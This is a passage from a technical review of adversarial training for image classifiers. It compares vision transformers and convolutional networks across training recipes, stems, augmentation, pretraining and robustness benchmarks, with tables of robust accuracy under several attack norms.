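Mo and colleagues present this as a difference between transformers and CNNs because, they argue, CNNs benefit from such augmentation only with weight averaging. Li and Spratling later found that CutMix helped their PreActResNet-18 without averaging, which undermines that contrast.

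Other parts of the training mattered far more than augmentation. Starting from ImageNet weights instead of random ones raised robust accuracy by about 16 points on average. From a random start, ViT-B underfit, reaching only about 30% robust accuracy even on its training images. Without gradient clipping, which limits the size of each weight update, ViT-B and DeiT-S ended at 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. By contrast, *SAFER* (Gopal, Yang et al., 2025) describes ViTs as particularly prone to adversarial overfitting because of their size and complexity. Both problems can occur at different stages or on different data, and augmentation should reduce overfitting but worsen underfitting.

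Mo and colleagues also weakened the attacks early in training, by ignoring the gradient through randomly chosen attention layers or by removing the perturbation from random patches. With both methods, ViT-B on CIFAR-10 rose only from 49.1% to 50.0%, but ConViT-S, a transformer with a built-in bias toward nearby patches, rose from 30.6% to 48.9%. Like the ε warm-up and Bai and colleagues' gradual augmentation, these methods let the network learn an easier task first.

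*Towards Robust Vision Transformers* (2026) also divides adversarial training into two stages, but does so to reduce a possible conflict between adversarially trained ViTs and hybrid designs that add CNN-like parts. It infers that the two may be incompatible from its finding that adversarially trained ViTs rely more on global than on local relationships in their early layers. It also traces how information reaches an attacker through different paths in a ViT, and identifies the residual path, which carries a layer's input past the layer unchanged, as a major weak point. The two-stage method improved both robustness and generalisation across several ViT variants. But the proposed incompatibility can't be a general rule, because XCiT-S12, which contains convolutions, beat the plain DeiT-S by 4 points under the light recipe of Debenedetti and colleagues.

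### Conditions that change the sign of the effect

Dataset size and training length together determine how often a network sees each image. Rebuffi and colleagues showed their networks each CIFAR-10 image 400 times, which caused overfitting that CutMix could reduce. Debenedetti and colleagues trained for 110 epochs on a dataset about 25 times as large, where overfitting is less likely. The reversal seen in WideResNet-28-10 with extra data fits this account. The effect of training length alone is less clear. Mo and colleagues found no benefit from doubling training to 80 epochs, but they did not repeat the augmentation test at that length. Debenedetti and colleagues also cite a Swin-S that another group trained adversarially on ImageNet for 300 epochs without heavy augmentation. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.8%, so long training does not necessarily need heavy augmentation to succeed.

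The best direct evidence is for the effect of model capacity, because Li and Spratling found that AutoAugment helped one CNN and harmed a smaller one on the same data. But capacity has to be judged relative to the difficulty of the task. XCiT-S12 is more than twice the size of PreActResNet-18, yet heavy augmentation harmed it on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and much larger images.

Differences in starting weights may explain part of the disagreement about transformers. Debenedetti and colleagues trained theirs on ImageNet from random weights, so the networks had to learn the classes, the augmented images and the attacks all at once. Mo and colleagues began adversarial training with networks that could already classify photographs. Singh and colleagues later started from weights trained without attacks and used heavy augmentation successfully on ImageNet.

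The studies also used different numbers of attack steps. Mixing helped in the experiments of Rebuffi and colleagues and of Mo and colleagues, which used ten steps, while heavy augmentation caused problems in those of Bai and colleagues, which used one. Even with ten steps, however, RandAugment harmed ViT-B on CIFAR-10. Separating these causes would require training the same transformer on the same data with and without heavy augmentation, from random and from pretrained weights, and with one attack step and with several.

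## Experiments that vary architecture and training together

The experiments that disagreed about heavy augmentation used different networks, starting weights and attack steps. Singh and colleagues varied architecture and training within one series of runs on ImageNet. They gave each of three networks two different stems and adversarially trained all six versions with each of four recipes. The 24 trained networks can be used to compare architectures under the same recipe, or recipes on the same architecture.

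### Six networks and four recipes

The three networks are ViT-S (22 million parameters), ConvNeXt-T (29 million) and isotropic ConvNeXt-S (22 million). Isotropic ConvNeXt-S has the layout of a ViT and cuts the image into 16 × 16 patches, but it uses depthwise convolutions instead of attention. It helps to separate the effect of attention from the effect of a hierarchical layout, because ViT and the usual ConvNeXt differ in both.

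The convolutional stem for the two isotropic networks has four 3 × 3 convolutions, each halving the resolution, so the final grid matches that of 16 × 16 patches. ConvNeXt-T normally starts with 4 × 4 patches, so its convolutional stem needs only two such layers. LayerNorm and GELU follow each convolution. The new stem adds 3.3% to the parameters of ViT-S and 0.1% to those of ConvNeXt-T, too little for network size to explain its effects.

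Each recipe keeps the changes made by the one before it:

1. random starting weights, random crops as the only augmentation, and 50 epochs;
2. starting weights from ordinary training on ImageNet;
3. heavy augmentation, with RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix and Random Erasing;
4. 300 epochs instead of 50.

All the runs used two-step attacks at 4/255. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget.

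| Network | Stem | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 | Recipe 3 | Recipe 4 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | patch | 37.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% | 48.6% | 11.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T | convolutional | 37.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% | 49.5% | 11.9 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | patch | 31.7% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 44.2% | 12.5 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | convolutional | 33.5% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 45.9% | 12.4 |
| ViT-S | patch | 31.8% | 39.1% | 39.2% | 44.0% | 12.2 |
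| ViT-S | convolutional | 34.4% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 48.1% | 13.7 |

With 5,000 test images, each figure has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. Differences between networks are somewhat more precise because every network was tested on the same images, but each row reflects only one training run per recipe.

### Dividing the credit

With convolutional stems, the better recipe added 13.7 points to ViT-S and 11.9 to ConvNeXt-T, while the gap between the two networks shrank from 3.2 points to 1.4. The recipe therefore mattered several times as much as the choice between these two families. It is tempting to turn this into a percentage, but the percentage depends on the order of the calculation. ViT-S with the weakest recipe and ConvNeXt-T with the strongest differ by 15.1 points, which can be split in two ways:

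$$49.5 - 34.4 = \underbrace{(48.1-34.4)}_{\text{recipe, }13.7} + \underbrace{(49.5-48.1)}_{\text{architecture, }1.4}$$

$$49.5 - 34.4 = \underbrace{(37.6-34.4)}_{\text{architecture, }3.2} + \underbrace{(49.5-37.6)}_{\text{recipe, }11.9}$$

Architecture accounts for 9% of the difference in the first line and 21% in the second. With patch stems, the same calculation gives 27% or 32%. The stem is part of the architecture, so the share attributed to architecture also depends on which two networks are compared.

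The gap did not shrink steadily either. With convolutional stems, ViT-S led ConvNeXt-T by 2.1 points under the second recipe but trailed it by 3.5 under the third. The choice of recipe could therefore have determined which model a study reported as more robust.

Better starting weights added between 4.5 and 9.9 points. Weights from the larger ImageNet-21k brought no consistent further gain, so the benefit seems to come from starting with a network that can already classify photographs. The better starting weights came from ordinary training with heavy augmentation, so augmentation may explain some of the second recipe's gain, although the adversarial training in that step used only crops.

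### What heavy augmentation added

Heavy augmentation raised ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy by 4.9 points with a patch stem and 5.3 with a convolutional stem. With the same stems, it changed ViT-S by +0.1 and −0.3 points, and isotropic ConvNeXt-S by −0.4 and +0.3. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S has no attention but responded like ViT-S, so the absence of attention probably doesn't explain ConvNeXt-T's gains. The hierarchical layout is a likelier cause, though ConvNeXt-T is also the largest of the three models.

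Training for 300 epochs then added about 2 points to ConvNeXt-T and 3.8 to 5.7 points to the isotropic networks. Singh and colleagues infer that isotropic networks need longer training to benefit from heavy augmentation. This is plausible, but they did not train any network for 300 epochs with crops alone, so longer training might have helped just as much without the heavy augmentation.

One of the paper's appendices says the third recipe also introduced label smoothing and weight averaging, while another lists both among the general settings. Either way, they can hardly explain the five-point difference. Raising label smoothing from 0 to 0.2 changed robust accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and Singh and colleagues saw little or no effect from weight averaging.

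The choice of baseline matters more. Their first two recipes used crops without flips or colour jitter, which is less augmentation than most "light" recipes have. For two networks with convolutional stems, they also tested the level in between:

| Augmentation, 50 epochs from trained weights | ViT-S | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|
| Crops | 44.3% | 42.2% |
| Crops, flips and colour jitter | 43.6% | 45.3% |
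| Heavy | 44.0% | 47.5% |

Flips and colour jitter produced more than half of ConvNeXt-T's five-point gain. Heavy augmentation added only another 2.2 points, and 0.4 for ViT-S. The disagreement with Debenedetti and colleagues, who found light augmentation best, is therefore smaller than the five-point gain suggests.

Starting weights seem to explain much of the remaining difference. When Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt with heavy augmentation, training failed from random weights but succeeded from trained ones, even with a single attack step. ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem reached 46.4% with one step and 47.5% with two. A weak attack during training therefore doesn't by itself make heavy augmentation harmful, at least for this network. The failed run also shows that the order in which changes are added affects how much each seems to contribute. If they had added augmentation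 before better starting weights, augmentation would have looked very harmful, and the starting weights would have received credit for the recovery.

Augmentation also interacts with weight decay. A tenfold increase in weight decay had helped Debenedetti and colleagues' XCiT after they removed heavy augmentation. With heavy augmentation, the same increase lowered ViT-S from 44.0% to 37.2% and ConvNeXt-T from 47.5% to 27.5%. This fits their suspicion that weight decay and heavy augmentation have partly the same effect.

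### Turning a ResNet into a ConvNeXt

The grid changes whole networks or their stems, while Croce and Hein made smaller changes, following the steps by which Liu and colleagues had turned a ResNet-50 into a ConvNeXt. They trained every version normally and then adversarially for 16 epochs with one-step ℓ∞ attacks, using the same optimiser and learning rates throughout. They measured robust accuracy on 1,000 images against ℓ∞ attacks of radius 4/255 and ℓ2 attacks of radius 2. The adversarial training had not included ℓ2 attacks.

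| Version of the network | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.1% | 16.7% |
| with a patch stem only | 27.4% | 35.4% |
| with GELU only | 29.6% | 13.6% |
| with a patch stem and GELU | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| + wider layers with depthwise convolutions | 35.0% | 38.2% |
| + ConvNeXt's number of blocks per stage | 35.5% | 39.3% |
| + inverted bottleneck | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| + fewer activations and normalisation layers | 31.5% | 37.0% |
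| + LayerNorm instead of BatchNorm | 34.0% | 39.2% |
| + separate layers for lowering the resolution | 34.4% | 37.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T without Layer Scale | 36.5% | 36.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.9% | 29.5% |

The patch stem and GELU matter most. Neither did much for ℓ∞ accuracy alone, but together they added 5.3 points, more than half of the 9.8-point gap between ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T. Testing parts only one at a time would have missed this. With 1,000 images, the margin of error is nearly three points, so the ranking of the smaller effects is uncertain.

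Some parts of ConvNeXt appear to reduce robustness. Adding an inverted bottleneck lowered ℓ2 accuracy by 10 points. This design makes the middle of each block wider than its ends, whereas a ResNet makes it narrower. Layer Scale, a set of learned multipliers on each block's output, raised ℓ∞ accuracy by 1.4 points but lowered ℓ2 accuracy by 7.2.

Croce and Hein then trained three of these networks for 100 epochs. A ResNet-50 with GELU reached 36.7% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks. Adding a patch stem and wider depthwise layers raised this to 44.0%, close to ConvNeXt-T's 46.2%. The modified ResNet beat two adversarially trained transformers, XCiT-S (41.7%) and DeiT-S (35.6%), but it needed up to three attack steps during training to stay stable. The transformers came from other groups with their own training recipes, so only the comparison among the three retrained networks is well controlled. Still,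 a ResNet can clearly reach this level of robustness without attention.

### RobArch: a search at fixed size

Larger networks are usually more robust after adversarial training, so a part that adds parameters can look useful merely because it makes the network bigger. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *RobArch*, trained more than 150 networks on ImageNet, for the most part holding the size near ResNet-50's 26 million parameters. To afford so many runs, they used a fast recipe of 15 epochs with one-step attacks and tested with PGD-10. The standard ResNet-50 reached 30.4% at 4/255. Some of the single changes had large effects:

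- 33.3% with more blocks in the first three stages, a single block in the last, and narrower layers to keep the size constant;
- 34.1% with SiLU in place of ReLU, and 33.1% with GELU;
- 33.1% with part of the reduction in resolution moved from the stem to the first stage;
- 32.6% with squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which use the image's content to rescale whole feature channels.

Three changes to layer width each helped a little, giving 31.3% to 32.1%, but combining them gave 31.0%. Dense connections, which pass earlier feature maps directly to later blocks, made almost no improvement. Inverted bottlenecks reduced robustness, as Croce and Hein had also found.

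The final design, RobArch-S, combines the most useful changes. After longer training with stronger attacks, it reached 44.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 35.0% for a ResNet-50 trained the same way. Because the two models are nearly the same size, the 9.2-point gain is good evidence that architecture matters in adversarial training, even among CNNs. The design has no attention between image positions, although squeeze-and-excitation is sometimes described as attention over channels.

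In a follow-up, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, repeated the main steps with three training runs each, which few studies in this dispute have done:

| Cumulative changes to ResNet-50 | PGD-10 at 4/255 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| none | 30.6% | 0.15 |
| more depth, less width | 33.9% | 0.10 |
| convolutional stem with slower reduction | 34.9% | 0.31 |
| squeeze-and-excitation | 36.4% | 0.17 |
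| SiLU instead of ReLU | 39.7% | 0.27 |

Every step is much larger than the variation between runs. The table also suggests that chance can change the result of a single run elsewhere by roughly a few tenths of a point on a test set of 50,000 images.

*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports, from experiments on residual blocks, that many improvements designed for ordinary training carry over to adversarial training, sometimes after minor modification. Reducing the number of activations, which Liu and colleagues did to raise clean accuracy, is an exception. When Peng and colleagues cut the activations in a ResNet-50 block from three to two and then to one, robust accuracy fell from 30.4% to an average of 29.0% and then 24.8%.

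How much an architectural change helps also depends on the training method. On CIFAR-10, the full set of changes raised a WideResNet-28-10's accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.5% to 52.0% with standard adversarial training. With TRADES, a variant that also penalises the network when an attack changes its predictions, accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, from 51.8% to 52.1%.

Searching for architectures under a single training recipe can also reject a good network. With the fast recipe in *RobArch*, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T were not robust at all, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the optimiser and learning rate. Yet ConvNeXt-T reached 44.4% accuracy under AutoAttack in Debenedetti and colleagues' experiments. The parts the search selected are therefore the best for that recipe, but may not be for others.

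### Why the stem matters

Croce and Hein improved a ResNet by giving it a patch stem, while Singh and colleagues improved ViTs by replacing the patch stem with a convolutional one. These results seem to disagree because the studies compared patch stems with different alternatives. A ResNet's own stem has one large convolution and pooling, while the newer convolutional stems use several small filters.

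Shrinking the image more gradually seems to help against ℓ∞ attacks. Peng and colleagues kept 4 × 4 filters in a ResNet-50's stem but moved them in smaller steps, so neighbouring filters overlapped more and the stem shrank the image less. Robust accuracy rose from 31.7% with four-pixel steps to 33.2% with one-pixel steps. Overlap alone did little for ConvNeXt-T. When Singh and colleagues enlarged its stem filters to 7 × 7 but kept four-pixel steps, ℓ∞ accuracy rose only from 46.5% to 46.6%.

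In the ViT, where a patch stem reduces each side of the image sixteenfold in one layer, the convolutional stem added between 2.6 and 5.2 points. In ConvNeXt-T, which starts with a fourfold reduction, it added at most one point. The versions with convolutional stems had up to 100 extra epochs of ordinary training before recipes 2 to 4, because no trained weights existed for the new stems. This extra training cannot explain the whole gain, since the stem added 2.6 points to ViT-S when training started from random weights.

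Filter size matters more for attacks in other norms. Singh and colleagues tried several stems on ConvNeXt-T, with heavy augmentation and trained weights everywhere except in the stem:

| First layers of ConvNeXt-T | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 patches | 46.5% | 38.1% | 14.9% |
| 7 × 7, then 3 × 3 | 47.6% | 38.8% | 18.7% |
| 5 × 5, then 3 × 3 | 47.4% | 44.2% | 21.2% |
| 3 × 3, then 3 × 3 | 46.2% | 47.8% | 27.7% |

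The two smallest designs performed almost identically when Singh and colleagues gave both full ordinary training first, so part of the trend came from untrained stems. Smaller filters were also not always better. In ViT-S, a stem of two 7 × 7 layers reached 32.3% under ℓ1 attacks, compared with 27.0% for the four 3 × 3 layers, but it was 3 points worse under ℓ∞.

Croce and Hein offered an explanation for the patch stem's large effect on ℓ2 robustness. For any perturbation δ of d values,

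$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

For a whole colour image at 224 × 224, √d is about 388, but a 4 × 4 colour patch has 48 values, and √48 is about 7. If the stem makes the network work on small separate groups of inputs, training against ℓ∞ attacks should also prepare it for ℓ2 attacks. This can't be the whole explanation, because networks with overlapping convolutional stems transfer robustness to ℓ2 attacks at least as well as those with patch stems.

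The benefit of a convolutional stem is specific to adversarial training at standard budgets. Shao and colleagues found that, among ordinarily trained networks, hybrids with convolution-like first layers were less robust to tiny perturbations than plain ViTs. *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (2021) reports the opposite for a small DeiT, but its main test was FGSM, an attack too weak to resolve the disagreement. Coarser patches can even improve robustness to natural changes in images. When Wang and colleagues gave CNNs a stem with 16 × 16 patches, scores rose by at least 1.2 points on all their robustness benchmarks and by up to 6.6 on images with altered textures, while clean accuracy fell.

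### Robustness to attacks in other norms

All the networks in this section were trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, so testing them with ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks shows how much of their robustness carries over to attacks they were not trained on. Architectures can differ greatly in this respect. When Singh and colleagues retested Bai and colleagues' two networks, DeiT-S and a ResNet-50 with GELU, the two had similar accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, at 36.6% and 35.5%. Under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2, DeiT-S reached 41.4% and the ResNet-50 18.2%. Under ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 75, they reached 21.8% and 3.9%.

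The 23-point gap between Bai and colleagues' networks favors the transformer, but a patch stem could account for most of it, since Croce and Hein's raised a ResNet-50's ℓ2 accuracy by almost 19 points without any attention. *Exploring the Relationship between Architecture and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) offers further evidence for transformers. It found, across 20 adversarially trained architectures, that they often carry robustness over to other norms better, and it links this to the sparser weights that attention tends to produce.

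Singh and colleagues' final networks support this at small sizes but not at large ones. The small networks below trained for 300 epochs and the large ones for 250.

| Network | Stem | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | patch | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | convolutional | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ViT-S | patch | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S | convolutional | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
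| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| ViT-B | convolutional | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |

Among the small networks, changing the stem moved ℓ2 accuracy by 10 to 13 points, while ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T with the same stem differed by 2 points or less. Among the large ones, ViT-B led ConvNeXt-B by 7.2 points under ℓ2 and 8.7 under ℓ1, though it was slightly behind under ℓ∞. The stem can't explain this lead, because in 50-epoch runs a ViT-B with a patch stem had 52.1% accuracy under ℓ2 and 33.1% under ℓ1, ahead of ConvNeXt-B with either stem.

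Training also changes robustness to unseen attacks. Three groups trained a ConvNeXt-T with a patch stem, and its ℓ2 accuracy was 30.6% in Croce and Hein's version, 38.0% in Singh and colleagues' and 45.3% in Debenedetti and colleagues', which had the lowest ℓ∞ accuracy of the three. In Singh and colleagues' grid, heavy augmentation lowered ConvNeXt-T's ℓ2 accuracy by 4.3 points with a patch stem and raised it by 5.4 points with a convolutional stem. Comparing a single pair of networks is therefore weak evidence of how well a whole family resists unseen attacks.

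### A factorial study of fine-tuning

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) crosses architecture with training more systematically than Singh and colleagues' cumulative recipes do. It adapts 40 pretrained networks to six small data sets, each with two adversarial losses and three ways of fine-tuning, and searches for good settings separately for each of the 1,440 combinations. It therefore avoids imposing one family's settings on another. One loss is standard adversarial training, and the other is TRADES:

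$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy error on the clean image x. The second term, weighted by β, measures how much the prediction for the attacked image x′ differs from the prediction for x.

After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, a convolutional network ranked first on each of the six data sets, and a ConvNeXt-B trained with TRADES ranked first overall. The ranking combines accuracy on clean images, on corrupted images and under attacks in three norms, so it does not measure adversarial robustness alone. The effect of the loss again depended on the architecture. TRADES helped convolutional and hybrid networks more than standard adversarial training did, while the two losses were about equal for networks built on attention, so an experiment with only standard adversarial training would have underrated the convolutional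 networks.

The amount of fine-tuning also changed which starting weights were best. Adversarially pretrained networks ranked in the top three places when fine-tuning lasted only five epochs or updated only the last layer. With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best adversarially pretrained network ranked ninth. Since the networks differed in pretraining as well as architecture, the success of ConvNeXt-B may be partly due to its large pretraining set. The study used the same standard augmentation throughout, so its results don't show how augmentation affects the architecture families.

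### Attention compared with the other parts

Comparing isotropic ConvNeXt-S with ViT-S tests the effect of attention most directly, because the two networks share a layout and are almost the same size. With patch stems, their ℓ∞ accuracies differed by at most 0.7 points under each of Singh and colleagues' four training recipes. With convolutional stems, the ViT led by 0.9 to 2.5 points. Changing the test resolution can matter as much. When Singh and colleagues tested each network at its best resolution instead of the 224 pixels used in training, the isotropic ConvNeXt with a patch stem gained 2.2 points and the corresponding ViT gained 0.2.

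Attention made a large difference under one set of conditions. With a patch stem, random initialization and only crops for augmentation, ViT-S had 35.5% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, compared with 20.8% for the isotropic ConvNeXt. Switching both models to convolutional stems put the ConvNeXt ahead by 0.8 points, and switching to pretrained weights also put it ahead. Under the strongest recipe, the two models differed by about a point in ℓ2 and ℓ1 accuracy with either stem.

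Other parts had larger or more consistent effects on ℓ∞ robustness. A convolutional stem added up to 5 points to a ViT. In Peng and colleagues' ResNet, a smooth activation added about 3 points, as did more depth with less width. The hierarchical ConvNeXt-T beat the isotropic ConvNeXt by 3.6 to 4.4 points under the strongest recipe, although its extra 6 million parameters may have helped. For small networks, these details predict robustness after adversarial training better than whether the network is a transformer. Singh and colleagues did not train an isotropic ConvNeXt of ViT-B's size, so it is unknown whether the same holds for ViT-B's lead under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks.

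## Large comparisons of adversarially trained models, and the effect of scale and data

Singh and colleagues compared a handful of networks under tightly controlled conditions, so they could not cover many architectures or very large networks. Benchmarks of dozens of adversarially trained networks are less tightly controlled, but they can show whether size and training data affect robustness more than the choice between a transformer and a CNN.

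### The ARES benchmark

In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested 55 ImageNet models, some with ordinary and some with adversarial training. Their benchmark, ARES-Bench, replaces single scores with robustness curves. For each image x_i, a binary search finds the smallest budget ε\*(x_i) at which the attack succeeds. The curve then gives the share of the n images that survive any budget ε:

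$$\mathrm{acc}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\varepsilon^{*}(x_i) > \varepsilon\big]$$

Among ordinarily trained models, some of the most accurate on clean images, such as Swin-B and XCiT-L, lose accuracy fastest as the perturbation budget grows, while ViTs lose it most slowly. The ranking of adversarially trained models at 4/255 mostly holds at other budgets. One exception is a ResNet-152 that another group had trained with a larger budget. Its accuracy was 41.0% at 4/255, against 46.7% for Liu, Dong and colleagues' own ResNet-152, but it was more accurate than theirs at 8/255.

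The table gives their results for the networks they trained themselves, using three-step attacks at 4/255. They tested on 1,000 images, so each figure has a margin of error of about three points.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24 million | 67.0% | 34.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 42 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 57 million | 72.4% | 46.7% |
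| Wide-ResNet-50 | 66 million | 70.5% | 39.3% |
| ViT-S | 21 million | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| ViT-B | 83 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 48 million | 77.3% | 54.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84 million | 77.2% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 189 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-S | 47 million | 76.6% | 55.6% |
| Swin-B | 84 million | 76.6% | 57.3% |
| Swin-L | 187 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Swin and ConvNeXt make the best comparison because their models are closely matched in size and were trained with the same recipe. Swin leads at every size, but only by 0.5 to 2.2 points. On the RobustBench leaderboard, which tests on 5,000 images and is reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page, Swin-B has a robust accuracy of 56.16% and ConvNeXt-B 55.82%, while Swin-L has 59.56% and ConvNeXt-L 58.48%. Each network was trained only once, so the 0.34-point gap between the B models is no evidence that Swin is more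 robust, and the 1.08-point gap between the L models is weak evidence.

Roughly quadrupling the size, from S to L, adds 5.8 points to ConvNeXt and 6.7 to Swin, several times the difference between the two families. But size does not explain all the differences in robustness. ViT-B is also a transformer, is as large as Swin-B and was trained with the same recipe, yet it trails Swin-B by 7.6 points. Wide-ResNet-50 is larger than ResNet-101 but less robust. Pre-training may also have helped the largest networks, since Liu, Dong and colleagues' conclusion suggests that they began adversarial training of their larger models from weights pre-trained on ImageNet-21k.

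The ResNets trained for 95 epochs with SGD (380 passes per image), while the other networks trained for 300 epochs with AdamW (1,200 passes per image). An older released ResNet-50 kept 36.9% accuracy on the same images and a released Wide-ResNet-50 kept 41.7%, both better than the versions in the table, so the recipe may also have suited ResNets badly. The paper's abstract says that adversarial training works especially well on transformers, but that contrast depends largely on these ResNets.

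In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) confirmed the figures for ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L on the same 1,000 images. They note that the four recipes were not identical, which matters when interpreting the 20-point gap between ResNet-101 and Swin-L. In their own experiment, 60 people saw images designed to make two of the networks disagree and chose between the two labels. Each network matched their choices about half the time, as expected by chance. Swin-L was no closer to human judgement than ResNet-101, despite its much higher robust accuracy.

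Liu, Dong and colleagues credit the strong results of ConvNeXt and Swin to patch inputs, large filters, and fewer activation and normalisation layers, but they did not test these features one at a time. Croce and Hein did, in a sequence of changes, and the step that removed activation and normalisation layers lowered ℓ∞ robustness. Some of the features that the better networks share may therefore not contribute to their robustness.

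### Augmentation and pre-training within ARES

The same study includes an ablation of the training recipe, mostly on Swin-S. Weight averaging here means the running average of weights that Rebuffi and colleagues combined with CutMix on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Training choices | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-S | none of those below | 73.9% | 48.7% |
| Swin-S | RandAugment | 74.5% | 49.7% |
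| Swin-S | RandAugment, Mixup | 76.4% | 54.9% |
| Swin-S | RandAugment, Mixup, label smoothing | 76.9% | 55.4% |
| Swin-S | the same, weight decay 0.01 | 77.1% | 54.7% |
| Swin-S | the same, weight decay 0.05 | 76.7% | 54.4% |
| Swin-S | the same, weight decay 0.1 | 76.7% | 53.7% |
| Swin-S | RandAugment, Mixup, label smoothing, weight averaging | 76.6% | 55.6% |
| Swin-B | full recipe, random starting weights | 76.6% | 57.3% |
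| Swin-B | full recipe, ImageNet-21k weights | 77.5% | 57.4% |
| Swin-B | full recipe, SimMIM weights | 77.2% | 55.9% |
| ViT-B | full recipe, random starting weights | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ViT-B | full recipe, CLIP weights | 69.0% | 42.8% |

Mixup accounts for 5.2 of the 6.9 points that Swin-S gained, and it also raised clean accuracy. Debenedetti and colleagues found nearly the reverse on XCiT-S12, which gained 9.4 points when they removed heavy augmentation. Nobody has separated the possible explanations. XCiT-S12 trained for 110 epochs on one-step attacks and Swin-S for 300 epochs on three-step attacks, and either difference could matter. Architecture could matter too, since Swin is hierarchical, like the ConvNeXt-T that gained from heavier augmentation in Singh and colleagues' grid.

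Liu, Dong and colleagues added Mixup only after RandAugment, so the effect of Mixup alone is unknown, and they did not test CutMix separately. More importantly, they ran no ablation on a CNN, so the study cannot show whether Mixup helps a transformer more than a comparable CNN. ConvNeXt would have been the obvious choice for that ablation because it used the same recipe as Swin.

Swin-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21k was about as robust after 100 epochs as one trained from scratch, so the main benefit of pre-training was speed. SimMIM, which trains a network to fill in hidden parts of images, brought no gain. Starting from the weights of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, lowered ViT-B's robustness by nearly seven points. Singh and colleagues saw much larger gains from pre-trained weights, but they trained for only 50 epochs, so the value of pre-training probably depends on how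 long the adversarial training lasts.

Pre-training data matter far more for natural changes to images. Liu, Dong and colleagues averaged results over ten test sets, including corruptions, sketches and unusual viewpoints. Without adversarial training, pre-training on ImageNet-21k raised this average from 35.4% to 57.4% for ViT-L and from 51.0% to 57.4% for ConvNeXt-L, closing the gap between the transformer and the CNN. Adversarial training lowered the average for most networks, including ConvNeXt-B (from 49.3% to 42.9%), but raised it from 35.8% to 39.1% for ViT-B. Liu, Dong and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples serve as augmentation for ViTs, which have few built-in assumptions about images.

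### Twenty architectures under three norms

ARES-Bench mainly measures resistance to the kind of attack used in training. *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) examines how well that resistance carries over to attacks under other norms. This paper is the published version of the 20-architecture study that linked transformers' results to sparse weights.

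On CIFAR-10, they trained all 20 networks the same way, for 100 epochs with AdamW, AutoAugment and ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. They then attacked each network in three norms, with budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 1.5 for ℓ2 and 40 for ℓ1. "Worst case" in the table is the share of all test images that a network classifies correctly under every attack.

| Network | Parameters | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | PGD, ℓ2 | PGD, ℓ1 | Worst case |
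|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 (hierarchical transformer) | 12.4 million | 38.2% | 35.8% | 46.1% | 33.5% |
| CoAtNet (hybrid) | 17.0 million | 39.9% | 33.8% | 42.3% | 32.2% |
| ViT | 9.8 million | 38.0% | 30.9% | 39.3% | 29.2% |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.7 million | 31.8% | 29.3% | 36.5% | 27.4% |
| VGG (CNN) | 14.7 million | 41.7% | 26.8% | 31.5% | 25.3% |
| Swin | 27.4 million | 41.3% | 26.6% | 30.5% | 25.0% |
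| WideResNet | 55.9 million | 44.1% | 22.6% | 23.7% | 20.9% |
| ResNet | 23.5 million | 45.4% | 17.5% | 15.9% | 14.3% |
| CvT (hybrid) | 19.5 million | 33.7% | 12.8% | 9.3% | 8.8% |

The ResNets lead against the attack used in training, but PVTv2, CoAtNet and ViT lead by a wide margin against all three norms together. Liu, Tang and colleagues conclude that CNNs overfit the training attack while transformers often generalise better. But CvT, which combines attention with convolution, comes last, and VGG, an old and plain CNN, matches Swin. MLP-Mixer comes close to ViT without any attention.

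Two smaller experiments suggest that the labels "transformer" and "convolutional network" obscure what makes a model robust. CoAtNet has stages that can use either attention or convolution. Its worst-case accuracy was 30.3% with attention in three of its four stages and 27.6% with convolution in all four. The all-convolutional version was still nearly twice as accurate as the ResNet in the worst case.

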